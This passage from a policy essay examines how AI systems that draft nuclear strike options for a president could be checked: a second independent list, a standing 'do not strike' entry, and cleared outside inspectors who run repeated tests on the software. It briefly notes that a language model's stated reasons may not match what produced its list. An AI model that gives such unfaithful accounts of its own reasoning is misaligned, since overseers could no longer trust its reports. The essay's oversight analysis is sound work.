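A second list helps most when its mistakes are different from the first list's, not necessarily fewer. The chance that both lists lack a useful option is the chance that the first misses it, multiplied by the chance that the second also misses it when the first has. In the table below, which uses invented figures, a language model writes the first list and has a 20 per cent chance of missing the option.

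| Who writes the second list | Misses the option overall | Misses it when the first list has | Both lists miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model again | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| A different model | 20% | 60% | 12% |
| Staff who have not seen the first list | 50% | 50% | 10% |

The staff are much worse drafters than either model, but they make the best second authors because their errors are unrelated to the first model's. Real staff who use chatbots every day might lose some of that advantage.

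The main drawback of a second list is time. If each option takes two minutes to read and the president has eight minutes to decide, as assumed earlier, there would not be time to read two lists of three different options each, which would take 12 minutes. Somebody would have to merge the lists first, and whoever did so would become the option writer. In the shortest crises, a second team could help only by reviewing the preplanned options before the crisis. In a crisis lasting days, two teams could work side by side, although each new strike would still need legal review.

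Even then, a second list that arrives after the discussion may change nothing. Participants in Pogrebna and Paul's workshop said that once a group has a provisional consensus, people find it socially difficult to reopen the question. The list's proposals may also lack the backing to become real options. Kaysen had no planners to work out his raid, and Lemnitzer's reply left Kennedy with no new option. A second team would need some way to order the planning staff to develop what it proposed.

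### A standing entry for not striking

The least demanding proposal is Weiner's standing entry for not launching. The entry could have the same layout as any other option, with a plain name, the expected consequences and a list of what the president could still do an hour or a day later. Reading it would take well under a minute. Planners would need to prepare most of it beforehand, including an estimate of which US forces would survive an attack and could still respond.

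Including a pause on every list would also mean that no adviser had to propose one. One workshop participant suggested that leaders may set de-escalatory options aside for fear of appearing hesitant. A pause is easier to consider when it is always listed. Including it would also help keep a little-noticed promise in the 2022 working paper to give leaders enough time to "consider courses of action in a crisis".

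Much would depend on the wording, since "absorb the attack" and "wait for confirmation" might describe the same decision, but few readers would see them as the same option. In a slower crisis, a single line would also lump together a conventional reply, a ceasefire offer and doing nothing at all, which need separate entries. Software should not rank the entry along with the strikes, because a score based on military damage would always put it last.

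Another, less obvious danger is that a list running from not striking to a massive attack could make a small nuclear strike more appealing, because people tend to favor middle options (the compromise effect). Weiner's experiment suggests the opposite, since adding the option not to strike drew people away from the least deadly strike. But the experiment compared lists with and without that option and didn't test where in the list it appeared.

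### Human filters and secret records

A planning officer could fairly object that these proposals hold software to a stricter standard than anyone applies to people. Human staff have always filtered options, usually without a label or a log, as when Holloway's staff chose what to leave out of Kissinger's briefing.

The reply is a good reason to apply the same checks to people. But machines have a real advantage, because an inspector can run repeated tests on them, which nobody could do with the Joint Chiefs of 1962. The inspector can change one weight in a scoring program, run it again and see which options appear. A language model may produce a different list each time it gets the same request, and the reasons it gives may not be what produced the list. But the inspector can repeat the request a hundred times and count how often a blockade appears.

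That advantage disappears if nobody outside the drafting office can check its work. Strike plans are secret for good reason, and a record of discarded options might be even more sensitive, because it could show an enemy what the United States believes it cannot do. But secrecy also shields mistakes and institutional preferences from scrutiny, as when the Joint Chiefs barred civilian contractors from war games of the current plan. RSIS observes that nuclear states have consistently been reluctant to disclose any details of their NC3 systems. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether France, Britain or the United States is keeping the 2022 promise on "informing" decisions. The General Assembly asked only for voluntary reports that do not harm national security.

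Some proposals would at least give more people access to these secret systems. The Federation of American Scientists' memo calls for a standard risk assessment of AI in nuclear systems, including tests on operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. Testers could also use these sessions to see whether people notice a missing option. But STRATCOM and the Pentagon's AI office would carry out the assessment, so the command that writes the strike options would help judge the software that drafts them.

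The European Leadership Network's *Guarding the unthinkable* (2025) argues for regular reviews of nuclear safety, security and reliability, and for more openness about them. It suggests that Britain tell Parliament and the public more, and that the three Western nuclear powers write a joint NPT paper on the subject. They could use that paper to define "informing". Without revealing any targets, a government could also publish whether its staff must declare the use of AI, whether a separate team reviews the preplanned options and whether every list includes the option not to strike. Checking that staff followed the rules would still require inspectors who have security clearances and do not answer to the people writing the list.
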